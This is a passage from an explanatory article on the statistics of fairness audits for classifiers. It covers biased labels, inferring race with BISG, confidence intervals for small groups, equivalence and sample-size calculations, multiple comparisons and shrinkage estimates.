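Each model did reasonably well at finding patients with the other outcomes, yet the Black share of the top group nearly doubled from the first model to the last. Human review made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. That difference could easily be due to chance.

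The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed the label to a combination of predicted health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Chronic conditions are an imperfect label too. Doctors record a condition only when a patient sees them, so worse access to care could hide illness among Black patients, and the true gap might be larger than the recorded one. Test results support the main finding, since Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score. Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme, but the study did not test this.

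Obermeyer and colleagues' remedy was a better label, not a different statistical technique, and more data about each patient can't substitute for that. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same health-care example to challenge the common practice of giving a model all available information. When the label is biased, an extra feature may improve predictions of that label only by helping the model reproduce the bias.

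### Arrests as a record of crime

Criminal justice has a similar problem, because courts want to know who will commit a crime but usually have data only on who gets arrested. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people reoffend in each of two groups, and that police arrest 30 of the 40 in a heavily policed group but only 20 of the 40 in a lightly policed one. Nobody innocent gets arrested. The table compares two imaginary models, one that identifies every reoffender and one that identifies everyone who will be arrested:

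| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| **Model that predicts crime perfectly** | | |
| Of those not arrested, share rated high risk | 10 of 70 (14%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated high risk | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| **Model that predicts arrest perfectly** | | |
| Of those arrested, share rated high risk | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Of those who reoffended, share rated high risk | 30 of 40 (75%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

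In an audit based on arrests, the first model would appear unfair to the lightly policed group, although it makes no mistakes. The second model would appear fair, even though it rates more reoffenders in that group as low risk.

This affects how to read the COMPAS dispute, because both sides used rearrest to measure reoffending. If police were more likely to catch Black reoffenders, the white defendants whom ProPublica counted as not reoffending would have included more undetected reoffenders. They probably had higher scores than those who really did not reoffend, so the true gap in wrongful high-risk ratings would have been wider than the one ProPublica reported. The arrest data alone cannot show whether this happened. Employers face a similar problem with supervisors' ratings of the people they hire.

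### Guessing which group people belong to

Auditors also need to know who belongs to which group, and often nobody has asked. In US health care, records of race and ethnicity are frequently missing or unreliable. A common solution is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person identifies with each of six racial and ethnic groups. It starts with how people who share the person's surname described themselves in the census, then adjusts for where the person lives:

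probability of group, given surname and place ∝ (share of people with that surname in the group) × (share of the group living in that place)

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and Black Americans are three times as likely as white Americans to live in a certain area. Someone with that surname living there has a 0.5 × 3 / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1), or 75%, chance of being Black. The auditor can count that applicant with a weight of 0.75 in the Black group and 0.25 in the white group, which preserves more information than assigning everyone to their most likely group.

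Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, studied how errors in these probabilities affect measured performance gaps. A small example shows the difficulty. Of 200 applicants who would repay, 100 belong to group A and 100 to group B, but the auditor knows only where they live. North has 80 people from group A and 20 from group B, and South has the reverse. The lender refuses 10 of the 100 good payers in North and 30 of the 100 in South. Using the neighbourhood shares as probabilities, the auditor attributes 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30, or 14, of the refusals to group A and 26 to group B. The estimated false-negative rates are 14% and 26%, whoever the refused applicants really were:

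| Refused in North | Refused in South | True rate, group A | True rate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 from A, 2 from B | 6 from A, 24 from B | 14% | 26% |
| 10 from A | 10 from A, 20 from B | 20% | 20% |
| 10 from B | 30 from B | 0% | 40% |
| 10 from A | 20 from A, 10 from B | 30% | 10% |

The estimate is right in the first row because the lender refuses good payers from both groups equally often within each neighbourhood. In the other rows, the auditor finds a nonexistent gap, understates a large one, or misidentifies which group the lender mistreats. The third row is especially worrying because an audit based on neighbourhoods will tend to understate the harm if a lender turns people down for their race and not merely for where they live.

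Wastvedt and colleagues derive a formula for the error in a group's estimated false-negative rate:

error = [(1 − W) × F × e₁ − W × (1 − F) × e₂] / s

W is the estimated rate for the group, F is the rate for everyone, and s is the group's true share of the people who would repay. e₁ and e₂ are the average errors in the group probabilities, e₁ among good payers whom the lender refused and e₂ among those it approved. In the table's second row, according to the group probabilities, group B makes up 65% of refused good payers when it really makes up 50%, so e₁ is 15 points. Its share of approved good payers comes out at 46.25% instead of 50%, so e₂ is −3.75 points. With W at 26%, F at 20% and s at 50%, the formula gives an error of six points, exactly the difference between the estimated rate of 26% and the true rate of 20%.

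An auditor without the true group labels cannot calculate e₁ and e₂, but can try out a range of values, which is called sensitivity analysis. If neither error exceeds three points in either direction, the true gap in the example is between about 8 and 16 points, so group B really does have the higher false-negative rate. If errors of 15 points are plausible, the gap might be zero. (The correction requires subtracting the error from the estimate. Wastvedt and colleagues' text describes adding it, which makes no difference to the range when the assumed errors are symmetrical around zero.)

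Wastvedt and colleagues also offer a simpler bound, based on how far off the probabilities are about the group's share of all good payers. It is valid if the errors among refused and approved people go in the same direction, but can fail otherwise. In the second row, the probabilities are exactly right about group B's overall share, so the bound would be zero even though the estimate is six points off. The bound is also too loose to be useful for precision.

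Wastvedt and colleagues tried sensitivity analysis on a model that predicts osteoporosis diagnoses among women with Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Some differences in false-positive rates between racial and ethnic groups persisted even when they assumed large errors, provided those errors were unrelated to the model's mistakes. When they assumed the errors were perfectly related to the model's mistakes, and that the probabilities misstated each group's share by 20%, the ranges for all four groups overlapped. They consider errors that large very unlikely with BISG.

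But BISG is much less reliable for some groups than for others. Its AUC is at least 0.93 for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian American or Pacific Islander people, but 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. These were also the two smallest groups in the health insurance data examined by Wastvedt and colleagues, who expect chance to distort the results for groups that small more than errors in the inferred labels do.

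## How many people must a group contain before a gap means anything?

The number needed depends on the measure and on how small a gap the auditor wants to detect. Some measures have fewer useful cases than the group has members, because recall, for example, counts only qualified people and precision only accepted ones.

Suppose an employer's CV filter has sorted 200 applicants from a small group, of whom 20 could do the job well. The filter passes 14 of those 20 and 36 of the others. (The auditor somehow knows who is qualified, as in the lending examples.)

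| Measure | Cases it rests on | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 20 qualified applicants | 14 / 20 = 70% | 48% to 85% |
| Precision | 50 applicants passed | 14 / 50 = 28% | 17% to 42% |
| Accuracy | 200 applicants | 158 / 200 = 79% | 73% to 84% |

These results estimate how the filter would perform on a very large number of similar applicants. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The interval for recall is more than three times as wide as the one for accuracy, although both describe the same 200 people, because recall is calculated only from the positive cases among them. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a stress test of audits for medical risk models, likewise treats the number of positive cases in the smaller group as the sample size that matters for a recall gap.

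The filter rejects 6 of 20 qualified applicants in the small group and 100 of 500 in the larger one, so the false-negative rates are 30% and 20%. If the filter had passed one more qualified applicant in the small group, its rate would have been 25% and the gap would have halved. Even if the true false-negative rate were 20% in both groups, about one audit in five would find six or more rejections among the small group's 20 qualified applicants.

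### Three ways to calculate an interval

The textbook method is the Wald interval. With r for the observed rate and n for the number of cases, it is:

r ± 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the rate typically varies between samples. For 6 out of 20, the interval runs from 10% to 50%. The formula can mislead because it calculates the standard error as if the observed rate were the true one. If the filter had rejected none of the 20, the standard error would be zero and the interval would run from 0% to 0%, even though 20 people are too few to show that the filter never makes this mistake.

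The Wilson interval avoids this by testing every possible true rate. It keeps those for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates each standard error from the rate it is testing. Writing z for 1.96, the limits are:

[r + z²/2n ± z × √(r × (1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 15% to 52% for 6 out of 20, and 0% to 16% for 0 out of 20. For samples with no errors, a rule of thumb puts the upper limit at about 3/n, or 15% here.

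The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. The auditor draws 20 cases at random from the 20 observed, putting each back before drawing the next, and recalculates the rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For 6 out of 20, that is 10% to 50%, almost the same as the Wald interval. The bootstrap also fails when there are no errors, because every sample drawn from 20 correct decisions has no errors either.

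The 95% Wald interval often misses the true error rate in small groups. If the true false-negative rate is 10%, an audit of 20 qualified people has a 12% chance of finding no false negatives, and the interval then shrinks to a single point at 0%. Mostly for this reason, the Wald interval would contain the true rate in only 88% of such audits, compared with 96% for the Wilson interval.

The Wald interval also doesn't improve steadily as samples grow. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often it contains the true rate. When that rate is 50%, the interval contains it about 95% of the time with 17 cases but only 92% with 40. When the rate is 0.5%, the figure falls from 94.5% with 591 cases to 79.2% with 592. These jumps occur because the number of errors must be a whole number, so a tiny change in sample size can push the true rate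 just outside the interval for a common error count. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, reached a similar conclusion from 80,000 simulated tests of language models, with 3 to 100 questions each. Wald and bootstrap intervals were too narrow, and even with 100 questions the 95% Wald interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals did well, but they assume that cases are independent, and they too were unreliable when questions came in related clusters. An audit has the same problem if several of its 20 cases are repeat applications from one person.

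The bootstrap is still useful for measures that have no convenient interval formula. *meval*, a toolbox for auditing medical models (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), uses Wilson intervals for rates such as accuracy and recall, and offers the bootstrap for any other measure.

### An interval for the gap

An auditor who wants to compare two groups needs an interval for the difference between their rates. The statistician Robert Newcombe's method builds one from the two Wilson intervals. If the groups' observed rates are r₁ and r₂, with lower limits l₁ and l₂ and upper limits u₁ and u₂, then:

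lower limit = (r₁ − r₂) − √((r₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − r₂)²)

upper limit = (r₁ − r₂) + √((u₁ − r₁)² + (r₂ − l₂)²)

The lower limit allows for the sample having overstated the first group's rate and understated the second's, and the upper limit allows for the reverse. For the CV filter, the Wilson intervals are 15% to 52% for the small group and 17% to 24% for the large one, and the interval for the ten-point gap runs from −6 to 32 points. The filter might reject qualified people in the small group far more often than in the large one, or slightly less often.

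Newcombe compared eleven methods, mainly in groups of 5 to 50. According to *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials*, he found that this method's interval contained the true difference more reliably than that of any simple alternative. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely and then updates on the data. For the CV filter, it gives a probability of about 88% that the false-negative rate really is higher in the small group. Many readers will find that probability easier to understand than an interval, but it doesn't show whether the gap is large enough to matter.

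### Two common misreadings

People often compare two groups by checking whether their separate intervals overlap, but this can mislead, because the intervals can overlap even when chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Suppose a filter rejects 60 of 200 qualified people in one group and 40 of 200 in another. The Wilson intervals, 24% to 37% and 15% to 26%, overlap, yet Newcombe's interval for the gap is 1.5 to 18 percentage points, which excludes zero. For the true rates to be equal, there would have to be two large sampling errors in opposite directions, which is less likely than one such error. The square roots in Newcombe's formula account for this.

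The other, more serious misreading is to conclude that a classifier is fair because the gap is not statistically significant, as auditors sometimes do. At the usual level, that only means the gap's 95% interval includes zero. The method in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies a model as fair if zero lies within the confidence intervals. The CV filter would pass that test, although its false-negative rate could be 32 points higher in the small group. A company could also make a pass more likely by testing fewer people, because a smaller sample generally widens the interval.

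The chance of detecting a real gap, called statistical power, depends heavily on group size. In a simulation in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), the same planted gap of 0.15 was statistically significant in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling a non-significant result "unresolved". *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. If a filter rejects 20% of qualified people overall and a group has only one qualified member, rejecting that person gives the group a false-negative rate of 100% but doesn't prove that the filter is biased.

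Roy and colleagues found that significance can also be a poor guide to which gaps are largest. They tested synthetic patient data for gaps across 15 characteristics, such as income and insurance status. The size of a gap correlated only moderately (0.56) with how often it was significant. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap the test could reliably detect for that characteristic.

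A statistically significant gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still have causes other than bias. When Sutariya and Petersen audited a model that detects skin cancer, its accuracy differed significantly between groups of patients, apparently mostly because their base rates differed. They found no significant differences in AUC, which does not depend on the base rate.

### Showing that a gap is small

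To show that two groups have similar error rates, an auditor needs an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be acceptable, and assumes that the true gap is at least that large unless the data show otherwise. In practice, the classifier passes if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin. (The standard version uses a 90% interval, because it consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level. A 95% interval is slightly stricter.)

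With a margin of five points in either direction, four audits of false-negative rates might turn out as follows:

| Rejected in one group | Rejected in the other | 95% interval for the gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 100 of 500 | −6 to 32 points | Unresolved |
| 60 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 1.5 to 18 points | A real gap that may or may not exceed the margin |
| 420 of 2,000 | 400 of 2,000 | −1.5 to 3.5 points | Equivalent |
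| 1,100 of 5,000 | 1,000 of 5,000 | 0.4 to 3.6 points | A real gap, but within the margin |

The last audit would fail a test for any difference at all and the first would pass it, which is the opposite of what someone who cares about the size of the gap would want.

Choosing the margin requires a judgement about harm that can't be derived from statistics. Auditors should choose it before they see the results, since one who has already seen a four-point gap may be tempted to set a five-point margin. Equivalence tests also need a lot of data. If the true false-negative rate is 20% in both groups, each group needs about 1,100 qualified people for an 80% chance of passing with a five-point margin.

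*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the right test depends on who is conducting the audit. An outside auditor usually wants to be able to conclude that a model is unfair, so the test should start by assuming that any gap between groups is small enough to tolerate. A company checking its own model may want to conclude that it is fair, so its test should start by assuming that the gap is too large to tolerate.

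### Working out the sample size in advance

Singh and colleagues derive a formula for the number of people an auditor needs. Suppose the true gap is G and the auditor will tolerate a gap of up to T, which may be zero. The argument has four steps:

1. The estimated gap varies between samples, with a variance of σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂. Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people sampled from each group, and σ₁² and σ₂² depend on the measure. The square root of this variance is the standard error, SE.
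2. The test reports an excessive gap if the estimate is more than 1.96 × SE above T.
3. In 80% of samples, the estimate will be higher than G − 0.84 × SE.
4. The test therefore has 80% power when G − 0.84 × SE = T + 1.96 × SE, or SE = (G − T) / 2.80.

If n is the total number of people and w is the share of them from the first group, squaring both sides and solving for n gives:

n = 2.80² × [σ₁²/w + σ₂²/(1 − w)] / (G − T)²

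The variances for the main measures are:

| Measure | σ² for one group |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | selection rate × (1 − selection rate) |
| Accuracy | accuracy × (1 − accuracy) |
| Recall or false-negative rate | recall × (1 − recall) / base rate |
| False-positive rate | false-positive rate × (1 − false-positive rate) / (1 − base rate) |
| Precision | precision × (1 − precision) / selection rate |

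The divisions are needed because only some people count towards each measure. If a quarter of a group is qualified, the auditor has to sample four people, on average, to find one who counts towards recall. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* makes the same adjustment for medical tests, dividing by the share of patients who have the disease.

To detect a false-negative rate of 30% in one group against 20% in the other, the auditor needs 2.80² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1², or about 290, qualified people in each group. At a base rate of 25%, that means about 1,160 people per group. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number:

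| False-negative rates | Qualified people needed per group | People needed per group at a 25% base rate | People needed per group at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 80 | 310 | 790 |
| 30% and 20% | 290 | 1,160 | 2,900 |
| 25% and 20% | 1,090 | 4,360 | 10,900 |
| 22% and 20% | 6,500 | 26,000 | 65,000 |

Large gaps can be established with far fewer people than small ones. Buolamwini and Gebru's test of face-analysis software included only about 270 darker-skinned women, but that was enough to put Microsoft's error rate for them between about 16% and 26%, far above its rate for lighter-skinned women.

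The audit of the CV filter had too little power to be of much use. With 20 qualified people in one group and 500 in the other, it had only about a 16% chance of detecting a gap if the true false-negative rates were 30% in the small group and 20% in the large one. For an 80% chance, the small group's rate would have to be about 52%. Adding people to the large group would barely help, since almost all the uncertainty comes from the small group. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 30% and 20%, the auditor would need about 220 qualified people in the small group.

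These figures are approximate because the formula relies on the same normal approximation as the Wald interval. Singh and colleagues describe a one-sided test, which looks for a gap in only one direction, but use 1.96, the cut-off for a two-sided test. This makes the figures somewhat high, since a one-sided test at the 5% level would need about a fifth fewer people. The two-sided figure is appropriate when the auditor doesn't know in advance which group the classifier might disadvantage.

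Singh and colleagues show that auditors who can choose whom to sample need the fewest people in total when the numbers from the two groups are proportional to σ₁ and σ₂, so equal numbers are best only when σ₁ and σ₂ are equal. Suppose the false-negative rate is about 20% in both groups, but 40% of the first group is qualified and only 10% of the second. Then σ₁² is 0.4 and σ₂² is 1.6, so σ₂ is twice σ₁ and the auditor should sample twice as many people from the second group.

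Singh and colleagues illustrate the formula with a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They compared its performance for white and Black people, took the gaps they found as the true ones, and calculated the total sample needed to detect each with 80% power:

| Measure | Gap | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 9 points | 855 |
| Recall | 11 points | 1,379 |
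| Precision | 6 points | 4,364 |
| True-negative rate | 3 points | 6,540 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.3 points | 846,671 |

Detecting the recall gap took 1.6 times as many people as detecting the gap in selection rates, even though the recall gap was larger. All these totals assume the best split between the groups. Only 2,562 of the 38,869 people in the test data were Black, so detecting the gap in selection rates with a simple random sample would take nearly 3,400 people rather than 855.

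It makes more sense to plan an audit around the smallest gap that would justify changing the model than around whatever gap the model happens to have. The gap in the last row is 0.3 points, which few people would care about, yet confirming it would take data on 850,000 people.

### Variation that the interval leaves out

A confidence interval from one test set accounts for chance in which people were sampled, but not for chance in how the model was trained. Training a neural network usually involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. A number called the seed controls these choices, so changing only the seed produces a slightly different model.

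Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained the same small network 50 times on census data. Overall performance was fairly stable, but the gap in error rates between men and women varied widely, mainly because of the order of the training data. Predictions changed most for high-earning women, who were the smallest of the four groups formed by sex and income. Recall for women depends on the predictions for this group.

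Variation between training runs can exceed the uncertainty that auditors normally report. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy adapted a speech-recognition model six times with different random seeds (*Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, 2026). The share of words it got wrong for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.7 points between runs, while the bootstrap interval for a single run was only 1.8 points wide. Ordinary checks would not have revealed this, since the six models' error rates on a standard test differed by only 0.04 points.

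A larger test set does not remove the variation between random seeds. When Ginjala and colleagues increased their collection of accented speech from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the bootstrap interval for the gap between accents became nine times narrower, but the variation between seeds hardly changed. A larger and more varied training set reduced that variation for most comparisons.

Whether this matters depends on the question. An applicant rejected by a model has a complaint about that model, even if another seed would have produced a different result. But a company that retrains its model every month, or claims that a new training method is fairer, needs results from several runs. Ganesh and colleagues found that measuring the gap repeatedly late in a single run can substitute for several runs and takes less computation. In their experiments, these measurements varied about as much as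 those from separate runs.

Even a fixed model can give different results on different hardware or at lower numerical precision. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) audited a language model that predicted whether people were employed. A compressed version selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and the gap in selection rates between the sexes fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, which turned a fail into a pass under a five-point limit. Such reversals were uncommon and happened only where the gap's confidence interval included the limit, so an auditor who reported the interval would have known that the verdict could easily change.

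### Deciding whether to act

An organisation that finds a gap has to decide how to respond before the evidence is complete. In *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, Fan and Wang (2026) propose a rule for choosing whether to change the model, collect more data, monitor the gap or do nothing. The choice depends on the size of the gap, the probability that the true gap is large enough to matter, the width of the confidence interval and the number of qualified people in the smaller group. For example, if a large gap is based on few people, the organisation should collect more data under this rule.

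Simulations with a known true gap compared this rule with simpler ones. A false alarm meant changing a model unnecessarily, and missed bias meant failing to respond to a gap that mattered. The penalty combined the consequences of each decision, with missed bias weighted more heavily than false alarms.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed bias | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the size of the gap alone | 37.4% | 16.1% | 1.195 |
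| Act on the confidence interval alone | 22.7% | 44.8% | 1.624 |
| Always change the model | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1.505 |
| Fan and Wang's combined rule | 3.7% | 4.8% | 0.966 |

The combined rule made far fewer errors of both kinds than acting on the gap alone, but it reduced the cost by only 19%, presumably because waiting and collecting data also add to the cost. The error rates may not be fully reliable, because the table shows a 0.5% rate of missed bias for a rule that always changes the model, which should never miss any.

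Fan and Wang then applied the rules to 38 audits of standard datasets. Based on the size of the gap alone, 32 of the models needed changing. Under the combined rule, only 8 of these did, while 20 needed more data and 4 needed monitoring. This shows that there is often little evidence for a gap that looks large enough to act on. It does not prove that the other 24 changes would have been mistakes, because nobody knows the true gaps in these datasets.

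The rule did worst where real bias was rare. After Fan and Wang had tuned it on other simulations, its loss in this setting was 54.5% above that of the best possible rule, although it still did better than acting on the gap alone. It postponed action too often, which harms the qualified applicants whom the model goes on rejecting. Fan and Wang suggest that when the potential harm is serious, an organisation might sample more people from the affected group, combine evidence across groups or act as a precaution.

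When a group will never be large enough, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends looking for a different kind of evidence. An auditor can examine which features the classifier uses, how a protected category might influence them, and what the organisation's records show about its past decisions. For example, an auditor doesn't need 290 qualified deaf applicants to find that a CV filter marks people down for attending a school for deaf students.

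## What goes wrong when many small groups are compared at once?

An audit by race, sex and age together can involve dozens of groups, and chance affects the results for each one. Suppose a CV filter has a true recall of 80% in each of 20 groups, and the auditor has 50 qualified applicants from each. The standard error of each group's measured recall is 5.7 points, so the highest and lowest measurements will differ by about 21 points on average, although the filter works equally well for all 20 groups. If the auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

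Testing only the best group against the worst makes the problem harder to see. If an auditor had picked two groups of 50 in advance, a gap of 21 points or more would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the auditor picked these two because they were the furthest apart of 190 possible pairs. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content-moderation system, therefore tests every pair of groups and corrects for the number of tests.

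The group with the worst result also tends to score higher when it is measured again, even if the classifier hasn't changed. In this example, its measured recall would average about 69% in the first sample and 80% in a new one. *CIFA* (2026) proposes ranking the groups for which a face-analysis model performs worst, adjusting the model and then auditing it again. If the second audit uses new photos, part of any improvement may come from chance, so the auditor should also run the old model on the new photos.

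### Why summary measures exaggerate gaps

With dozens of groups, auditors often reduce the results to one number. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the usual summaries are statistically biased upward, meaning that on average they overstate how much performance really varies. In the example, the true value of each summary is zero:

| Summary | How the auditor calculates it | Average result in the example |
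|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | Best group minus worst group | 21 points |
| Mean deviation | Average distance from the mean of the groups | 4.4 points |
| Variance | Average squared distance from that mean | 0.0032, a standard deviation of 5.7 points |

(The variance divides by the number of groups minus one.)

The mean deviation is too high because distances cannot be negative. If a group's true recall equals the average, a sampling error in either direction moves its measured recall away from the average, so errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. The same applies to squared distances. The largest gap is too high because sampling error has usually raised the best group's result and lowered the worst group's. Lum and colleagues proved this upward bias for the mean deviation and the variance, and confirmed it for the largest gap by simulation.

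Chance inflates the largest gap between groups more when the groups are smaller, which can distort comparisons between traits. Suppose a model is 80% accurate for everyone and an auditor tests it on 5,000 people. If they fall into 15 equal age groups, the largest accuracy gap will average about 8 points. If they fall into 40 equal language groups, it will average about 15 points, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model is biased against some language groups.

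Common software does little to prevent this. Lum and colleagues found that Microsoft's Fairlearn and LinkedIn's LiFT reported summaries like these without measures of uncertainty. Sutariya and Petersen noted in 2025 that Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 still had no statistical tests.

### Correcting the variance

The variance is the easiest summary to correct, because the size of its bias is known:

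expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance

Each group's sampling variance is r × (1 − r) / n, the square of its standard error. Subtracting an average sampling variance of 0.0032 from a measured variance of 0.0050 gives a corrected estimate of 0.0018, or a standard deviation of about 4.2 points in true recall between groups. Lum and colleagues replace negative estimates with zero.

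This estimate needs a confidence interval, but the ordinary bootstrap gives a bad one. The measured rates already contain sampling error, and drawing new samples from the same data adds a second round of it. The variance of a resampled rate is:

2r × (1 − r) / n − r × (1 − r) / n²

In the example, this is about 0.0063, twice the original sampling variance. Subtracting the usual correction leaves about 0.003, even though the true variance is zero. Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" estimator subtracts both rounds of error from each bootstrap sample.

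They tested the three versions on simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups. Groups had either 50 members each or between 10 and 90, and accuracy was either 80% in every group or spread evenly from 10% to 90%. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true variance:

| | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
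| Equal accuracy, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal accuracy, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal accuracy, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the model worked equally well for everyone, an auditor using the ordinary bootstrap would have found differences between groups every single time.

The correction also changed the result on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on the Adult dataset, 1994 census records of 48,842 people, to predict who earned more than $50,000. They then measured how much its recall varied between five racial groups and between eight age groups, the oldest of which made up only 0.1% of the test data. The uncorrected intervals for this variation excluded zero for both traits, which would suggest real differences in recall, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

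Recall may still have differed between groups despite that result, because the variance can be low even when one group has much lower recall than the rest. Suppose recall is 80% in 19 groups and 50% in one. The standard deviation between groups is only 6.7 points, although the filter rejects half the qualified people in that one group. The variance also doesn't identify that group, so an auditor still has to check each group separately.

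### Correcting for many tests

An auditor who tests each group needs to limit false alarms across the whole set. The usual corrections start from p-values. A p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the true gap is zero. Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.02 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05:

| Method | What it keeps below 5% | Rule | Groups flagged |
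|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | The chance of a false alarm in each test | Flag every p-value below 0.05 | 5 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | The expected share of flags that are false | Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05 / 20, and flag k groups | 3 |
| Holm–Bonferroni | The chance of any false flag | Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 20, the next with 0.05 / 19 and so on, stopping at the first failure | 1 |

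An auditor who uses a stricter rule will miss more real gaps. At a cut-off of 0.05 / 20, the auditor needs nearly twice as many people per group as at 0.05 to keep an 80% chance of detecting a given gap. Correcting for tests of all 190 pairs would take about two and a half times as many as at 0.05.

Sutariya and Petersen reduce the number of tests by comparing each group only with its opposite, such as women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. This requires 20 tests instead of 190, but the example comparison leaves out younger men and older women, so a significant result cannot show whether the problem is sex, age or the combination. They also warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results, because the correction for multiple comparisons works only if it counts every comparison the auditor considered.

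Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, distinguish between certifying that a model works well enough for a group and flagging a group it fails. They consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, so they hold certificates to a stricter standard: the bounds on the gaps must hold for every group at once. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a new bootstrap sample from the audit data.
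2. For each group, calculate how far the gap in the new sample is from the gap in the original data, scaled to allow for the group's size.
3. Record the largest of these differences.
4. Repeat this many times, and use the value that 95% of the recorded differences stay below to set every group's margin of error.

The margin is wide enough to cover the group whose estimate is furthest off by chance, so it also covers the others. It is narrower than it would be if every test were treated as separate, because it accounts for overlap between groups, such as women and Black women.

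The guarantee holds only in large samples. In simulations, all the bounds held together about 82–84% of the time with 100 people and 88–91% of the time with 1,600, against a target of 90%. Small samples also made certificates rare. In one simulation, the method certified only 15% of the groups that should have been certified when the sample had 100 people, compared with 74% when it had 1,600.

To decide which groups to flag, Cherian and Candès use the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, which limits the expected share of flags that are false. Roy and colleagues use the same rule in their audits of medical models, and *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* also limits this share. If a model fails no group, every flag is false, so the rule also limits the chance of raising any flag, as *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out in a simulation with 26 groups.

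Cherian and Candès tried flagging on COMPAS, where "positive" means reoffending. They searched around 50 groups defined by race, sex and age for false-positive rates more than five percentage points above average. These correspond to false-negative rates in lending. The method flagged nearly every group under 25, and among Black defendants the high rates were concentrated in the young. ProPublica's comparison by race alone could not have shown this. Precision was at least five points below average for women, women under 25 and white women under 25, which fits the earlier finding that COMPAS overstated women's risk.

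### Borrowing information from similar groups

Corrections for multiple tests reduce false alarms but don't make the estimates for small groups any better. A hierarchical model does this by assuming that the groups' true rates come from a common distribution. It pulls each measured rate towards the average, a step called shrinkage, and pulls hardest where there is least data. One version, called empirical Bayes, uses this formula:

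estimate = average + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (measured rate − average)

Here σ² is the group's sampling variance and τ² is the variance between the groups' true rates. Suppose average recall is 80%, true recall varies between groups with a standard deviation of 5 points, and one group has a measured recall of 50%:

| Qualified people in the group | Weight on the group's own result | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
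| 10 | 14% | 76% |
| 100 | 61% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 52% |

For a group of ten people, 76% is a sensible estimate of recall if the group resembles the others. If its true recall is 50%, shrinkage has reduced a 30-point gap to 4 points. Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average across all groups, but the largest errors are for small groups on which the classifier performs unusually badly.

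Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) borrow information more selectively in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. They used records of diabetes patients to simulate a hospital that refers people for extra care if a model predicts they will soon be readmitted. An audit sample of 5,000 patients included 620 women over 80, but only six of them were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 groups formed by race, sex and age had fewer than 25 members.

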